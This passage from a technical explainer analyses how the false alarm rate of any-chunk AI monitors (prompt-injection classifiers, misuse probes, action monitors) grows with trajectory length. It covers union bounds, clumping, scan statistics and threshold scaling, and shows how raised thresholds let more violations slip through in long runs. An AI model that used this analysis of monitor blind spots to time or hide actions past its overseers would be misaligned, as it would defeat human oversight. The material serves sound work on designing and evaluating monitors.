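# How false alarm rates grow with context length when an AI monitor flags a run if any chunk is flagged

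## What is an any-chunk monitor, and why are agent transcripts scored in pieces?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The model issues a command, and the tool returns text, called a tool output, which helps the model choose its next command. A tool output might be a file, a web page or the result of a program. The full record of one run, called a trajectory, consists of the user's messages, everything the model wrote, its tool calls and all the tool outputs. Developers measure trajectories in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The context length is the number of tokens in the model's input.

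Agents work on real files and accounts, so companies often run a second system, called a monitor, alongside them. The monitor scores the agent's inputs or behaviour and raises an alarm when a score is high. Some monitors look for harmful requests from users or dangerous actions by the agent. Others look for prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file so that the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

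An any-chunk monitor flags a whole agent run if any chunk of it reaches the alarm threshold, where a chunk is whatever piece of the trajectory receives one score. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a payment module fails its tests. The agent opens 70 files, runs 40 commands and fetches 10 web pages, and a classifier scores each of the 120 tool outputs from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a prompt injection. None of them contains an injection, and 119 score below 0.3. The other is a guide for contributors, full of instructions about formatting and commit messages, and it scores 0.93. If the threshold is 0.9, the monitor raises a false alarm for the whole run, even though the classifier was wrong about fewer than 1% of the chunks.

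*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes monitors at two points in this loop for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first scans each tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. The second checks the agent's actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the second check, while shell commands and web fetches generally go through it.

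### Kinds of monitor and what each one scores

One common kind is the text classifier, a small language model used only to label text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters, labels a string as benign or malicious. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to prompt injection, treated each new tool output as a chunk, ran the larger version on each chunk separately, and replaced any flagged output with a short notice.

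A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token, instead of the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to do its own work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters that produces a new score at every token.

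The third kind is a general-purpose language model. The operator appends the text to a fixed prompt containing instructions and reads the model's verdict. Claude Code's action monitor works this way, with each action as a chunk. Prompted models work better on unfamiliar material, but Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of the service.

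A chunk can therefore be a token, a fixed span of tokens, a message, an action or a tool output. A monitor can also use context beyond the chunk it is scoring. When Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with prompted models, they gave those models each chunk together with the text that came before it, and the probe carries a running memory of the conversation. Claude Code's action monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool outputs.

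### Why cut the record up at all

The plainest reason is that many classifiers cannot take in a whole trajectory. Prompt Guard 2 has a window of 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting anything longer into segments and scanning them in parallel. Agent trajectories are far longer than that. In the test set of Alfano and colleagues the median was about 19,200 tokens and the longest about 221,000, and the ordinary coding sessions that they used as a separate check ran to as many as 1.02 million. At 512 tokens a piece, that makes roughly 38 chunks for the median trajectory, 430 for the longest one in the test set and 2,000 for the longest coding session. (Tokenizers differ between models, so these counts are approximate.)

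Scoring in pieces can also be faster. Separate chunks can go to separate copies of the classifier at once, so a page ten times as long need not take ten times as long to check. An agent that pauses for a security check after each of a hundred tool calls would be tiresome to use, so designers try to run the checks while the agent is thinking.

Transcripts are also scored in pieces so that a monitor can act before the run ends. A monitor that waits for the complete trajectory can report a deleted database but cannot prevent the deletion. This problem came up first with chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Its output classifier examines the answer as it streams out and stops it at the first token where the score passes the threshold. In a test on 10,000 outputs sampled from jailbreaking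 attacks, the system failed to stop the stream early enough in 1.17% of attempts. The probe in the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also scores the stream token by token. Because a single flag blocks the rest of the output, the probe's training method penalises confident false positives heavily. Any system that intervenes at the first high score is an any-chunk monitor, even if its designers don't use the term, because low scores later in the run cannot undo the intervention.

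The last reason is dilution. Take a trajectory of 400 chunks in which 399 are harmless and score 0.02, while one contains a violation and scores 0.99. The average is 0.022, against 0.020 for a run with no violation in it, and no sensible threshold separates those two numbers. The maximum is 0.99 against 0.02. Kramár and colleagues designed a family of probes around this point: they pick out the highest-scoring token instead of averaging, so that a small harmful portion of a long context does not get lost. (Averages and maxima are not the only options, and a later section compares the alternatives.)

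When a malicious instruction straddles the boundary between two chunks, neither part may look suspicious on its own. The usual fix is to overlap the chunks. F5's *Prompt Injection*, the documentation for a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model, gives a default chunk size of 128 tokens with an overlap of half that. Each new chunk then starts 64 tokens after the previous one, so any passage of up to 64 tokens fits entirely within at least one chunk.

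Overlapping the chunks takes more computation and produces more scores. A trajectory of 19,200 tokens gives 150 chunks of 128 tokens without overlap and 299 if each chunk overlaps the next by half. F5 warns that too much overlap mostly repeats work, while too little risks losing cues near the boundaries. The effect on false alarms is hard to infer from the doubled count, because two chunks that share half their text will often be wrong together. Kramár and colleagues use as much overlap as possible, moving a ten-token window forward one token at a time.

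### The any-chunk rule

Write s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the scores of the n chunks in a trajectory and τ for the threshold. The any-chunk rule is:

flag the trajectory if maxᵢ sᵢ ≥ τ

This is the same as a logical OR over the separate verdicts. Let rᵢ be 1 if sᵢ ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. If the largest score is at least τ, the chunk with that score is flagged, so at least one rᵢ is 1. Conversely, if some rᵢ is 1, that chunk's score is at least τ, so the maximum is too. The trajectory is therefore flagged exactly when r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ … ∨ rₙ = 1.

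Applying the any-chunk rule in layers gives the same result as applying it once, because a maximum of maxima is still a maximum. Alfano and colleagues score a chunk by its highest token score and a trajectory by its highest chunk score, so one token among 19,200 can flag the run. A monitor can also use different thresholds for different kinds of chunk and still take a single maximum. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold for user requests and another for the model's assistance, subtract the relevant threshold from each chunk's score, and take the maximum of the results.

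Adding a chunk can raise a run's maximum score but never lower it. With the threshold τ fixed, a benign run is therefore at least as likely to have raised an alarm by its end as by its halfway point.

A well-documented example of the rule is BrowseSafe, a detector of prompt injections in web pages from Purdue University and Perplexity, a company that makes an AI browser. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned to label raw HTML. When a page exceeds a fixed token limit, the system splits it into non-overlapping chunks, classifies them in parallel and combines the verdicts with an OR, so one malicious chunk is enough to flag the whole page. The agent then receives a placeholder explaining that the system blocked the content. According to the model card, the limit is 16,384 tokens, and the OR is meant to avoid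 missing malicious text deep inside a long page.

On a test set of 3,680 pages, BrowseSafe flagged 84.1% of the pages that contained an attack (its recall), and 97.8% of the pages it flagged contained one (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.904. Zhang and colleagues say they set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign pages not flagged, so their figure of 0.912 implies a false positive rate nearer 1.7% on the test pages.

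However, these numbers don't measure the OR rule, because the model was tested on whole pages of up to 80,000 tokens. At 16,384 tokens per chunk, the longest of those pages would become five chunks, each with its own chance of a false positive. The published figures don't show how this would affect the error rate.

### Three error rates, and the unit behind each

The chunk false positive rate, p, is the probability that the monitor flags a benign chunk. The trajectory false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a wholly benign trajectory at least once. The miss rate is the probability that it doesn't flag a trajectory containing a violation. Under the any-chunk rule, the monitor misses a violation only if every score in the trajectory is below τ. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes its false negative rate the same way, as the share of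 harmful examples whose highest token score is below the threshold.

That definition of a miss is generous to the monitor, because a false positive on a harmless chunk counts as a detection if there is a violation elsewhere in the run. Of the 2,828 harmful trajectories in Alfano and colleagues' test set, 168 had no flag at all, a miss rate of 5.9%. In 1,586 the first flag fell within the first chunk labelled harmful, and in 795 it came later. In the other 279, about one in ten, the first flag came before any chunk labelled harmful. These early flags could be false positives, but some may be correct, since the team checked flagged chunks with benign labels in harmful trajectories by hand and found that many did seem to contain harmful content.

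A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. For the same probe, tightening the threshold lowered the share of benign trajectories flagged from 5.44% to 0.98% and raised the miss rate from 5.9% to 19.8%.

A published "1% false positive rate" can't be interpreted without knowing what it is 1% of. The rates below come from the monitors already described, and the last three are for one probe at one threshold.

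| Monitor | False positive rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's action monitor (Anthropic) | 0.4% | benign actions |
| BrowseSafe (Zhang and colleagues) | 1% (stated target) | benign web pages |
| Cyber-misuse probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 5.44% | wholly benign trajectories |
| The same probe | 0.80% | chunks in wholly benign trajectories |
| The same probe | 10.83% | benign chunks in all trajectories |

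The largest of the probe's three figures is more than thirteen times the smallest. The any-chunk rule explains the gap between 0.80% and 5.44%, because a trajectory has many chunks and is flagged if any one of them is. The 10.83% figure is higher because it includes harmless chunks inside harmful trajectories, such as a refusal that follows a dangerous request, and the probe flagged 21.0% of those. Alfano and colleagues chose their threshold using the trajectory figure because a single false flag can interrupt a benign session.

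BrowseSafe's figure shows how the units nest. The system combines chunk verdicts into a verdict for the whole page, but a browsing agent may make dozens or even hundreds of tool calls in one task, so if we count interrupted tasks, each page is itself a chunk. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own 0.4% false positive rate, which "sounds small" but would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false positive ended the session. Converting that figure into a rate per session requires knowing how many actions the monitor checks in a session and whether its mistakes cluster.

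## How fast does the false alarm rate grow with the number of chunks?

The simplest way to turn a false alarm rate per chunk into a rate per run is to assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent, so a false positive on one chunk doesn't change the chance of a false positive on another. Real monitors' mistakes aren't independent, as the next section explains, but the independent case shows how quickly the false alarm rate can grow.

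Take a wholly benign trajectory of n chunks, each with the same chunk false positive rate p. The monitor passes any one chunk with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so it passes the first two with probability (1 − p)² and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case it raises a false alarm:

trajectory false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude Code's action monitor has a 0.4% false alarm rate. If its mistakes were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

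Doubling the length of a benign run squares its chance of raising no alarm. If 90% of benign runs raise no alarm in 100 chunks, 81% raise none in 200 and 66% raise none in 400.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which gives a handier form:

trajectory false alarm rate ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The product np is the expected number of false flags in the run. While np is well below 1, the false alarm rate is roughly np, so a run ten times as long is about ten times as likely to raise a false alarm. The rate grows more slowly as np approaches and passes 1, because a run with two false flags still counts as only one flagged run. A false alarm becomes more likely than not when e^(−np) falls below one half, at n = ln 2 / p, or about 0.69/p chunks. For the 0.4% monitor, that is 173 actions.

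| p | 10 chunks | 100 chunks | 1,000 chunks | 10,000 chunks | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | nearly 100% | 69 chunks |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% | 693 chunks |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 6,931 chunks |

Each tenfold increase in length cancels a tenfold improvement in the classifier.

Putting the average run length into the formula overstates the share of runs flagged when lengths vary. Suppose p is 0.1%, half of all runs have 10 chunks and the other half have 1,990. The average length is 1,000 chunks, for which the table gives 63%. But the monitor flags 1% of the short runs and 86% of the long ones, or about 44% overall. Using the average also obscures the fact that nearly all the false alarms affect people with long tasks.

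### A million tokens

Suppose an agent processes a million tokens of benign material, and the monitor splits the record into chunks of 512 tokens, the context window of Meta's *Prompt Guard*. That makes about 1,950 chunks. If the false alarm rate per chunk, p, is 0.1%, the chance that no chunk is flagged is 0.999^1,950, or 0.14, so the monitor flags about 86% of benign runs. The average run contains nearly two false flags.

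The same classifier would look acceptable on shorter runs. It would flag 3.7% of benign runs at the median length in Alfano and colleagues' test set (about 38 such chunks), but 35% at the longest (about 430 chunks).

To keep the trajectory false alarm rate at 1%, p would have to be about 5 in a million, since solving 1 − (1 − p)^1,950 = 0.01 gives p = 1 − 0.99^(1/1,950). That is one false positive in roughly 195,000 chunks, or 100 million tokens, and is almost 200 times stricter than 0.1%. Larger chunks would reduce n, but p would probably change too, because each chunk would contain more text that could trigger a false positive.

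### The family-wise error rate, and bounds that need no independence

Statisticians know this as the multiple testing problem. A researcher who runs many tests on data with no real effects in it will probably get a few "significant" results by chance. The family-wise error rate, a concept that John Tukey developed in 1953, is the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests. In an any-chunk monitor, each chunk is a test of the hypothesis "this chunk is benign", and the chunks of one trajectory form the family. The trajectory false alarm rate is therefore the family-wise error rate when all of those hypotheses are true. (The standard corrections, Bonferroni's and Šidák's, become rules for setting the threshold, which a later section covers.)

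Some of what statisticians know about this rate doesn't depend on independence at all. If chunk i has false positive rate pᵢ, then however the mistakes are related:

largest pᵢ ≤ trajectory false alarm rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The upper limit is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. In a large number of benign runs, every run with a false alarm contains at least one false flag, so there can't be more such runs than false flags. Dividing both counts by the number of runs shows that the false alarm rate is at most the average number of false flags per run, which is the sum of the pᵢ. When the sum exceeds 1, the upper limit is 1. The lower limit holds because a false flag on the chunk with the highest pᵢ is enough to flag the run.

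If a quirk of the run determines whether the monitor flags all of its chunks or none, the false alarm rate per run is p, however long the run is. If two false flags never occur in the same run, the rate is the sum of the per-chunk rates, np, which is the union bound. Independent chunks give a rate between these two. The actual rate can exceed the independent one, but only slightly when np is small. At p = 1% and ten chunks, independence gives 9.6% and the union bound gives 10%.

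Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies these bounds to probes that monitor agents. With ten chunks and a 5% false alarm rate per chunk, the rate per run could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and would be 40.1% if false alarms were independent across chunks. Gao points out that two monitors with identical error rates per chunk can have very different rates per run, and that testing more individual chunks won't reveal the difference.

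The union bound is more useful when p, the false alarm rate per chunk, is small. If p is 5 in a million, the sum over 1,950 chunks is about 1%, so the trajectory's false alarm rate is at most about 1%, however the chunks depend on each other. If p is 0.1%, the sum is 1.95, so the trajectory's rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured false alarms in simulated episodes where one agent repeatedly asks another for a secret that the second agent's operator has told it to protect. A probe scores each call to the second agent's model before the model writes anything, so a chunk is one call. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret. The episodes in which the second agent never gave the secret away had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance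 of being flagged, about 69% of episodes of that length would have a false alarm. The probe flagged 59% of these episodes, fewer than that estimate because the flags tended to cluster in the same episodes. This rate is still far too high for a monitor that halts the agent at every alarm.

### When some kinds of chunk are noisier than others

The formula so far uses one p for every chunk, but an agent's tool outputs are not all alike. With different rates and independent mistakes, the trajectory false alarm rate becomes

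1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≈ 1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

Each type of chunk adds its count times its rate to the expected number of false flags. Here is an invented run of 1,000 chunks:

| Type of chunk | Number in the run | p | Expected false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 900 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| Web pages | 80 | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Logs | 20 | 5% | 1.00 |

The monitor would flag 70% of benign runs like this one. Logs make up 2% of the chunks but account for 85% of the expected false flags. Removing every false positive on logs would lower the rate to 16%, while removing those on source code would lower it only to 67%.

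A detector's false alarm rate can vary widely with the type of text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on several kinds of benign text. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web-page chunks, 1.2% of emails and 9.8% of chunks from README files, the documents that introduce software projects. Liu also replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks without injections. The same detector flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs from AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and Slack, and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

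If mistakes are independent, an agent that reads 20 web-page chunks checked by this detector has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm. Adding a single README chunk raises that to 18.4%, so the README chunk adds about as much risk as the 20 web-page chunks together. Formatting seems to cause much of the false alarm rate on READMEs, as Liu found that stripping out the markup cut this detector's rate on them from 9.8% to 4.2%.

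An average p is therefore accurate only for text with the same mix of types as the test set. For the invented run above, the correct average is 0.117%. A test set made entirely of source code would have given 0.01%, and one with equal numbers of the three types would have given 1.7%. Both are too far off to predict the false alarm rate for real runs. Developers need to measure p separately for each tool, or on a sample with the same proportions as the agent's actual work.

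### More chunks, or different chunks?

Long runs have more chunks, but they may also contain different material. An agent still working after 1,000 chunks may be stuck on a bug, reading logs and retrying commands, while one that finished after 50 may have mostly read source code. If the material in longer runs also triggers more false alarms per chunk, the false alarm rate rises faster than the formula with a fixed p predicts, because the formula accounts only for the number of chunks.

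The value of p can also change when a monitor takes earlier context into account, because the same file may get a different score late in a run than at the start. This could happen even if the number of chunks stayed the same. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. Training directly on long inputs was possible, but it took more than ten times the resources for similar results.

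If false positives are independent across chunks and chunk count alone explains the growth, −ln(1 − F)/n should be about the same at every run length, where F is the trajectory false alarm rate for runs of n chunks. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of benign runs with 100 chunks. Chunk count alone would raise this to 18.5% for runs with 400 chunks, since 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185. If the monitor flags 30% of them instead, the false positive rate per chunk must be about 1.7 times as high in the longer runs, and the developer should look at what those runs contain. A result below 18.5% is harder to interpret, because either easier material or clustered mistakes could cause it.

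Differences in content can affect the false alarm rate more than differences in length. At the same threshold, the probe built by Alfano and colleagues flagged 5.44% of the benign trajectories in its main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, even though the longest coding session was more than four times as long as anything in the test set. The test set contained a lot of cybersecurity work close to the line between defence and attack, while ordinary programming looks much less like misuse. The rate also varied by source within the test set. The probe flagged 6.93% of benign trajectories from real deployments and 2.48% of those from the team's synthetic campaign. We therefore learn little about the effect of length by comparing short runs from one source with long runs from another.

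### Why a very small p is hard to verify

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on m independent benign chunks and gets no false flags. The monitor's false positive rate per chunk, p, could still be above zero, because the chance of getting no false flags is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is about 3/m.

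This is the rule of three, which drug-safety specialists use for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact equation is easy to solve.

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test could still flag most long benign runs. In Liu's tests, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 339 tool outputs from AgentDojo and none of the 1,533 from τ-bench. If we treat all 1,872 as independent, the upper bound on p is 0.16%, and at that rate the monitor would flag about 96% of benign million-token runs. Treating them as independent is generous, because many come from similar tasks. The bound also applies only to text like that in the test, and the same detector flagged 0.3% of the README,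 email and web-page chunks.

To show that p is at most 5 in a million, a developer would need about 600,000 independent benign chunks with no false flags. At 512 tokens each, that is roughly 300 million tokens, more than the 256.6 million in Alfano and colleagues' entire test set, which also includes harmful trajectories. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 5 in a million would average three false flags in a test of this size, and would produce none, and so pass, only one time in twenty. To have an even chance of passing, a monitor would need a rate of about 1 in a million.

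Testing whole runs needs about as much text but no assumption about how the monitor's mistakes are related within a run. If a monitor raises no alarm in 300 independent benign runs of a million tokens each, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its trajectory false alarm rate at 3/300, or 1%. Alfano and colleagues found no flags in 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, and the top of their 95% interval was 0.12%. The rule of three gives 0.09% for the same data because it is a one-sided bound and their interval was two-sided. The runs still need to be independent of one another, and Alfano and colleagues note that their error estimates leave out any dependence between sessions from the same code repository.

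## What changes when neighbouring chunks are not independent?

A monitor's false positives tend to come in groups. When chunks overlap, one odd-looking word can push several of them over the threshold. Topics and formatting also carry over from one chunk to the next. An agent that reads one chapter of a manual on network attacks will probably read the next, and a log that fills eight chunks has the same strange formatting in each. Other traits last for the whole run, so a security engineer's session may trip the monitor throughout and an accountant's may never trip it.

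Overlap and persistent topics correlate the results of nearby chunks, while a trait of the whole run correlates the results of all its chunks. Both usually make the trajectory false alarm rate lower than the independence formula predicts for the same average per-chunk rate p. Correlation between nearby chunks slows the rate's growth with context length, and run-level traits can stop that growth over a long range of lengths.

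### When some runs are noisier than others

Suppose that the per-chunk false alarm rate p differs from run to run, but that the monitor's mistakes are independent within each run. A run of n chunks then has a false alarm probability of f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For n above 1, the second derivative, −n(n − 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁻², is negative, so f is concave and each further increase in p adds less than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is never larger than the function's value at the average. Runs with different p therefore have a lower overall false alarm rate than they would if every run had the average p.

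The difference can be very large. Suppose p is 2% in 5% of runs and the monitor never flags anything in the rest, so the average p is 0.1%.

| Chunks per run | Every run has p = 0.1% | 5% of runs have p = 2%, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 5.0% |

At 1,000 chunks, both populations average one false flag per run. In the mixed population, the noisy runs have about 20 flags each and the others have none. Because one flag is enough to flag a run, the other 19 or so in each noisy run don't increase the number of flagged runs.

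The 5% figure can hide a much higher false alarm rate for some users. If the noisy runs all belong to security engineers, the monitor interrupts every long session they have. Ten-chunk tests would give little warning of this, because at that length the two populations' false alarm rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

In practice, the quiet runs' false alarm rate won't be exactly zero. If it is 1 in 100,000 per chunk, the monitor flags 5.9% of all runs at 1,000 chunks, 14% at 10,000 and 65% at 100,000. The curve flattens once nearly all the noisy runs have been flagged, then climbs again as the monitor flags more of the quiet ones.

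Variation within a run has the opposite effect, and a much smaller one. If every run has the same mixture of easy and difficult chunks, the false alarm rate is slightly higher than it would be if every chunk had the average p. The invented run of source code, web pages and logs in the previous section had a rate of 70%. If every chunk in it had the average p of 0.117%, the rate would be 69%.

### Clumps and the extremal index

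Suppose all runs are alike, but flags come in clumps because neighbouring chunks overlap or share a topic. In a run of 1,000 chunks with a per-chunk false alarm rate of p = 0.1%, the expected number of false flags is 1. If clumps contain five flags on average, the expected number of clumps is 0.2. Clumps far apart in the run are nearly independent, so the chance of having none is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. The monitor therefore flags about 18% of benign runs, compared with 63% if chunks were independent.

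In general, if θ is 1 divided by the average number of flags in a clump, then

chance of no alarm ≈ e^(−θnp)

Probabilists call this reasoning the Poisson clumping heuristic. Aldous (1989), in the chapter *The Heuristic*, describes its language as "more than slightly vague". *Approximating dependent rare events* (2013) states that the number of clumps should be roughly Poisson, and that the clumps should be roughly independent, with similar size distributions. Biologists face a similar problem when they look for the best match between two long DNA sequences, because a good match usually comes with several slightly shifted ones. Waterman and Vingron (1994), in *Sequence Comparison Significance and Poisson Approximation*, used the heuristic to estimate how surprising such a match is.

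The number θ is the extremal index, a term from Leadbetter's *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* (1983). Leadbetter considered sequences whose statistical behaviour is the same at every position, with a threshold that rises with n so that the expected number of exceedances, np, approaches a constant. If distant stretches of the sequence are nearly independent and the probability of no exceedance converges, that probability must tend to e^(−θnp) for some θ between 0 and 1. Leadbetter also showed how to read θ as the inverse of the average clump size. This reading is a very good guide, but it does not hold in every case, as Smith (1987) showed with a counterexample.

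One of Leadbetter's examples resembles a monitor whose score for each chunk also depends on earlier chunks. Each chunk brings a random shock, and the influence of every past shock is multiplied by ρ at each step. A chunk's score is the largest of the current influences. If the shocks have a suitably heavy tail, θ = 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, one alarming passage keeps the scores of later chunks high for a while, and the average clump has 1/θ = 5 flags.

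Coin tosses show how overlap between windows can lower the chance of an alarm. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever ten tosses in a row are heads, and we check 1,024 windows of ten tosses, each starting one toss after the last. Each window has a 1/1,024 probability of being all heads, so we expect one such window on average, and treating the windows as independent gives a 63% chance of an alarm. But after an all-heads window, the next window shares nine of those heads and needs only one more, so it is also all heads half the time. All-heads windows therefore come in clumps of two on average, so θ is ½ and the chance of an alarm is 39%. *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1989) gives a bound on the error of this calculation, which here is less than one percentage point.

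No single θ describes the security engineer's sessions. A flag on chunk 3 makes a flag on chunk 900 more likely, because it is evidence that the whole run is noisy. This violates Leadbetter's condition that distant stretches be nearly independent.

### Scan statistics

A monitor can also wait for several flags close together before it raises an alarm. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the monitor flags chunk i and 0 otherwise, and slide a window of w chunks along the run, one chunk at a time. The scan statistic is the largest count in any window:

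S = maxₜ (Yₜ + Yₜ₊₁ + … + Yₜ₊w₋₁)

The monitor raises an alarm if S reaches a threshold k. The any-chunk rule is the case where w = 1 and k = 1. If we add up scores instead of flags and divide by w, we get the highest rolling mean, which some probes use.

The distribution of S is awkward to calculate because neighbouring windows share all but one of their chunks. Joseph Naus began work on the problem in the 1960s, and later wrote a standard book on it with Joseph Glaz and Sylvan Wallenstein. Naus's *Approximations for Distributions of Scan Statistics* (1982) contains a simple formula:

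chance of no alarm in n chunks ≈ Q₂ (Q₃ / Q₂)^(n/w − 2)

Here Q₂ and Q₃ are the probabilities of no alarm in runs two and three windows long (2w and 3w chunks). The ratio Q₃/Q₂ is the probability of no alarm over one more window's length, given that there was none in the first two. The formula starts with Q₂ and multiplies by this ratio once for each additional w chunks. This assumes that only the recent past affects the chance of an alarm, which is reasonable because windows that share no chunks are independent if the flags on individual chunks are.

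For a case small enough to do by hand, suppose the monitor flags 10% of benign chunks independently and raises an alarm when it flags two neighbours, so w = 2 and k = 2. Q₂ is the chance that four chunks contain no two neighbouring flags. There are three ways for this to happen:

- no flags at all: 0.9⁴ = 0.6561
- one flag, in any of four places: 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.2916
- two flags that don't touch, in three possible arrangements: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0243

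The sum is 0.972. The same count for six chunks gives Q₃ = 0.9543. For a run of 20 chunks, the exponent is 20/2 − 2 = 8, so the chance of no alarm is 0.972 × (0.9543/0.972)⁸ = 0.839 and the false alarm rate is 16%. An exact calculation gives the same result to four decimal places. The any-chunk rule would flag 88% of the same runs.

*Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (Amărioarei, 2012) gives figures for a more realistic window of nine chunks. If each chunk has a 5% chance of a false flag and three flags in a window raise an alarm, the probability of no alarm is 0.97131 over 18 chunks (Q₂) and 0.95181 over 27 chunks (Q₃). For a run of 90 chunks, Naus's formula gives a false alarm rate of 17.4%, which matches the exact answer.

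That run has 82 overlapping windows, and each has a 0.84% chance of containing three or more flags. If the windows were independent, the false alarm rate would be 50%. *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with rates of convergence* (2014) warns against a similar shortcut, counting every window as a separate rare event. The shortcut fails when the alarm level is a fixed share of the window's length, because successes then clump. In this example, the 82 windows behave like about 23 independent ones.

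Cutting the run into ten separate blocks of nine would lower the rate further, to 8%, but could miss a burst of flags that straddled two blocks. Terranova faced the same trade-off in *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* when looking for short bursts of events in physics data. In Terranova's simulations, the sliding window detected bursts more often on average than a chi-squared test on fixed bins, which lost power when a burst fell across two bins.

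These figures assume that flags are independent, so only the overlap causes clumping. Waiting for several flags helps much less if benign flags come in clumps. Suppose the same 5% of chunks are flagged, but always five neighbours at a time. A run of 90 chunks then has 0.9 clumps on average, and practically every clump sets off the three-flag rule, so its false alarm rate is about 59% instead of 17%. The same clumping lowers the any-chunk rule's rate from 99% to 59%, so waiting for more flags has no benefit here.

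### How far the threshold must rise

To keep the false alarm rate steady as runs get longer, the threshold has to rise as fast as the highest score among n benign chunks typically grows. That growth rate depends on the tail of the score distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare.

If benign scores have an exponential tail, the share of benign chunks that score above a threshold s is proportional to e^(−λs), where λ is the decay rate. The expected number of false flags in a run of n chunks is then proportional to n × e^(−λs), so s must grow like ln n / λ to keep that number constant. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required threshold by about 2.3/λ.

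A Gaussian tail falls faster. The share of chunks more than s standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−s²/2), ignoring a slowly changing factor. To keep n × e^(−s²/2) constant as the number of chunks n grows, s must grow like √(2 ln n). This approximation holds for very large n and is crude at ordinary lengths. For 1,000 chunks it gives 3.7 standard deviations, while the median of the largest score is 3.2.

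The following thresholds keep the trajectory false alarm rate at 1% when chunks are independent. Both columns are in standard deviations above the mean benign score.

| Chunks per run | Gaussian scores | Exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 8.21 |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 10.51 |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 12.81 |

Even the slow growth of the threshold for Gaussian scores makes the monitor miss many more violations in longer runs. Suppose a violation occupies one chunk, and its score is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as benign scores and a mean 5 standard deviations higher. At these thresholds, the monitor would miss 10% of such violations in runs of 100 chunks, 23% in runs of 1,000 and 40% in runs of 10,000.

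Clumping allows a slightly lower threshold, because θn replaces n. Clumps of five reduce the Gaussian threshold for 1,000 chunks from 4.26 to 3.89 standard deviations. The effect is also small for the longest run of heads in a series of coin tosses, which has an exponential tail. From Arratia and colleagues' results, the longest run in n fair tosses is typically close to log₂(n/2), or about 9 heads in a thousand tosses and 19 in a million. Without clumping it would be log₂ n, one head more.

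Many monitors report a score between 0 and 1, so neither tail fits directly. Converting the scores to log-odds spreads out the top of the scale without changing their order, and a developer can then examine the tail. Coarse scores are a worse problem. If a prompted model gives its highest possible score to 0.1% of benign chunks, no threshold can bring p below 0.1% without switching the monitor off. Leadbetter's theory does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the upper tail has no large lumps of probability at single scores.

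### Estimating the effective number of chunks

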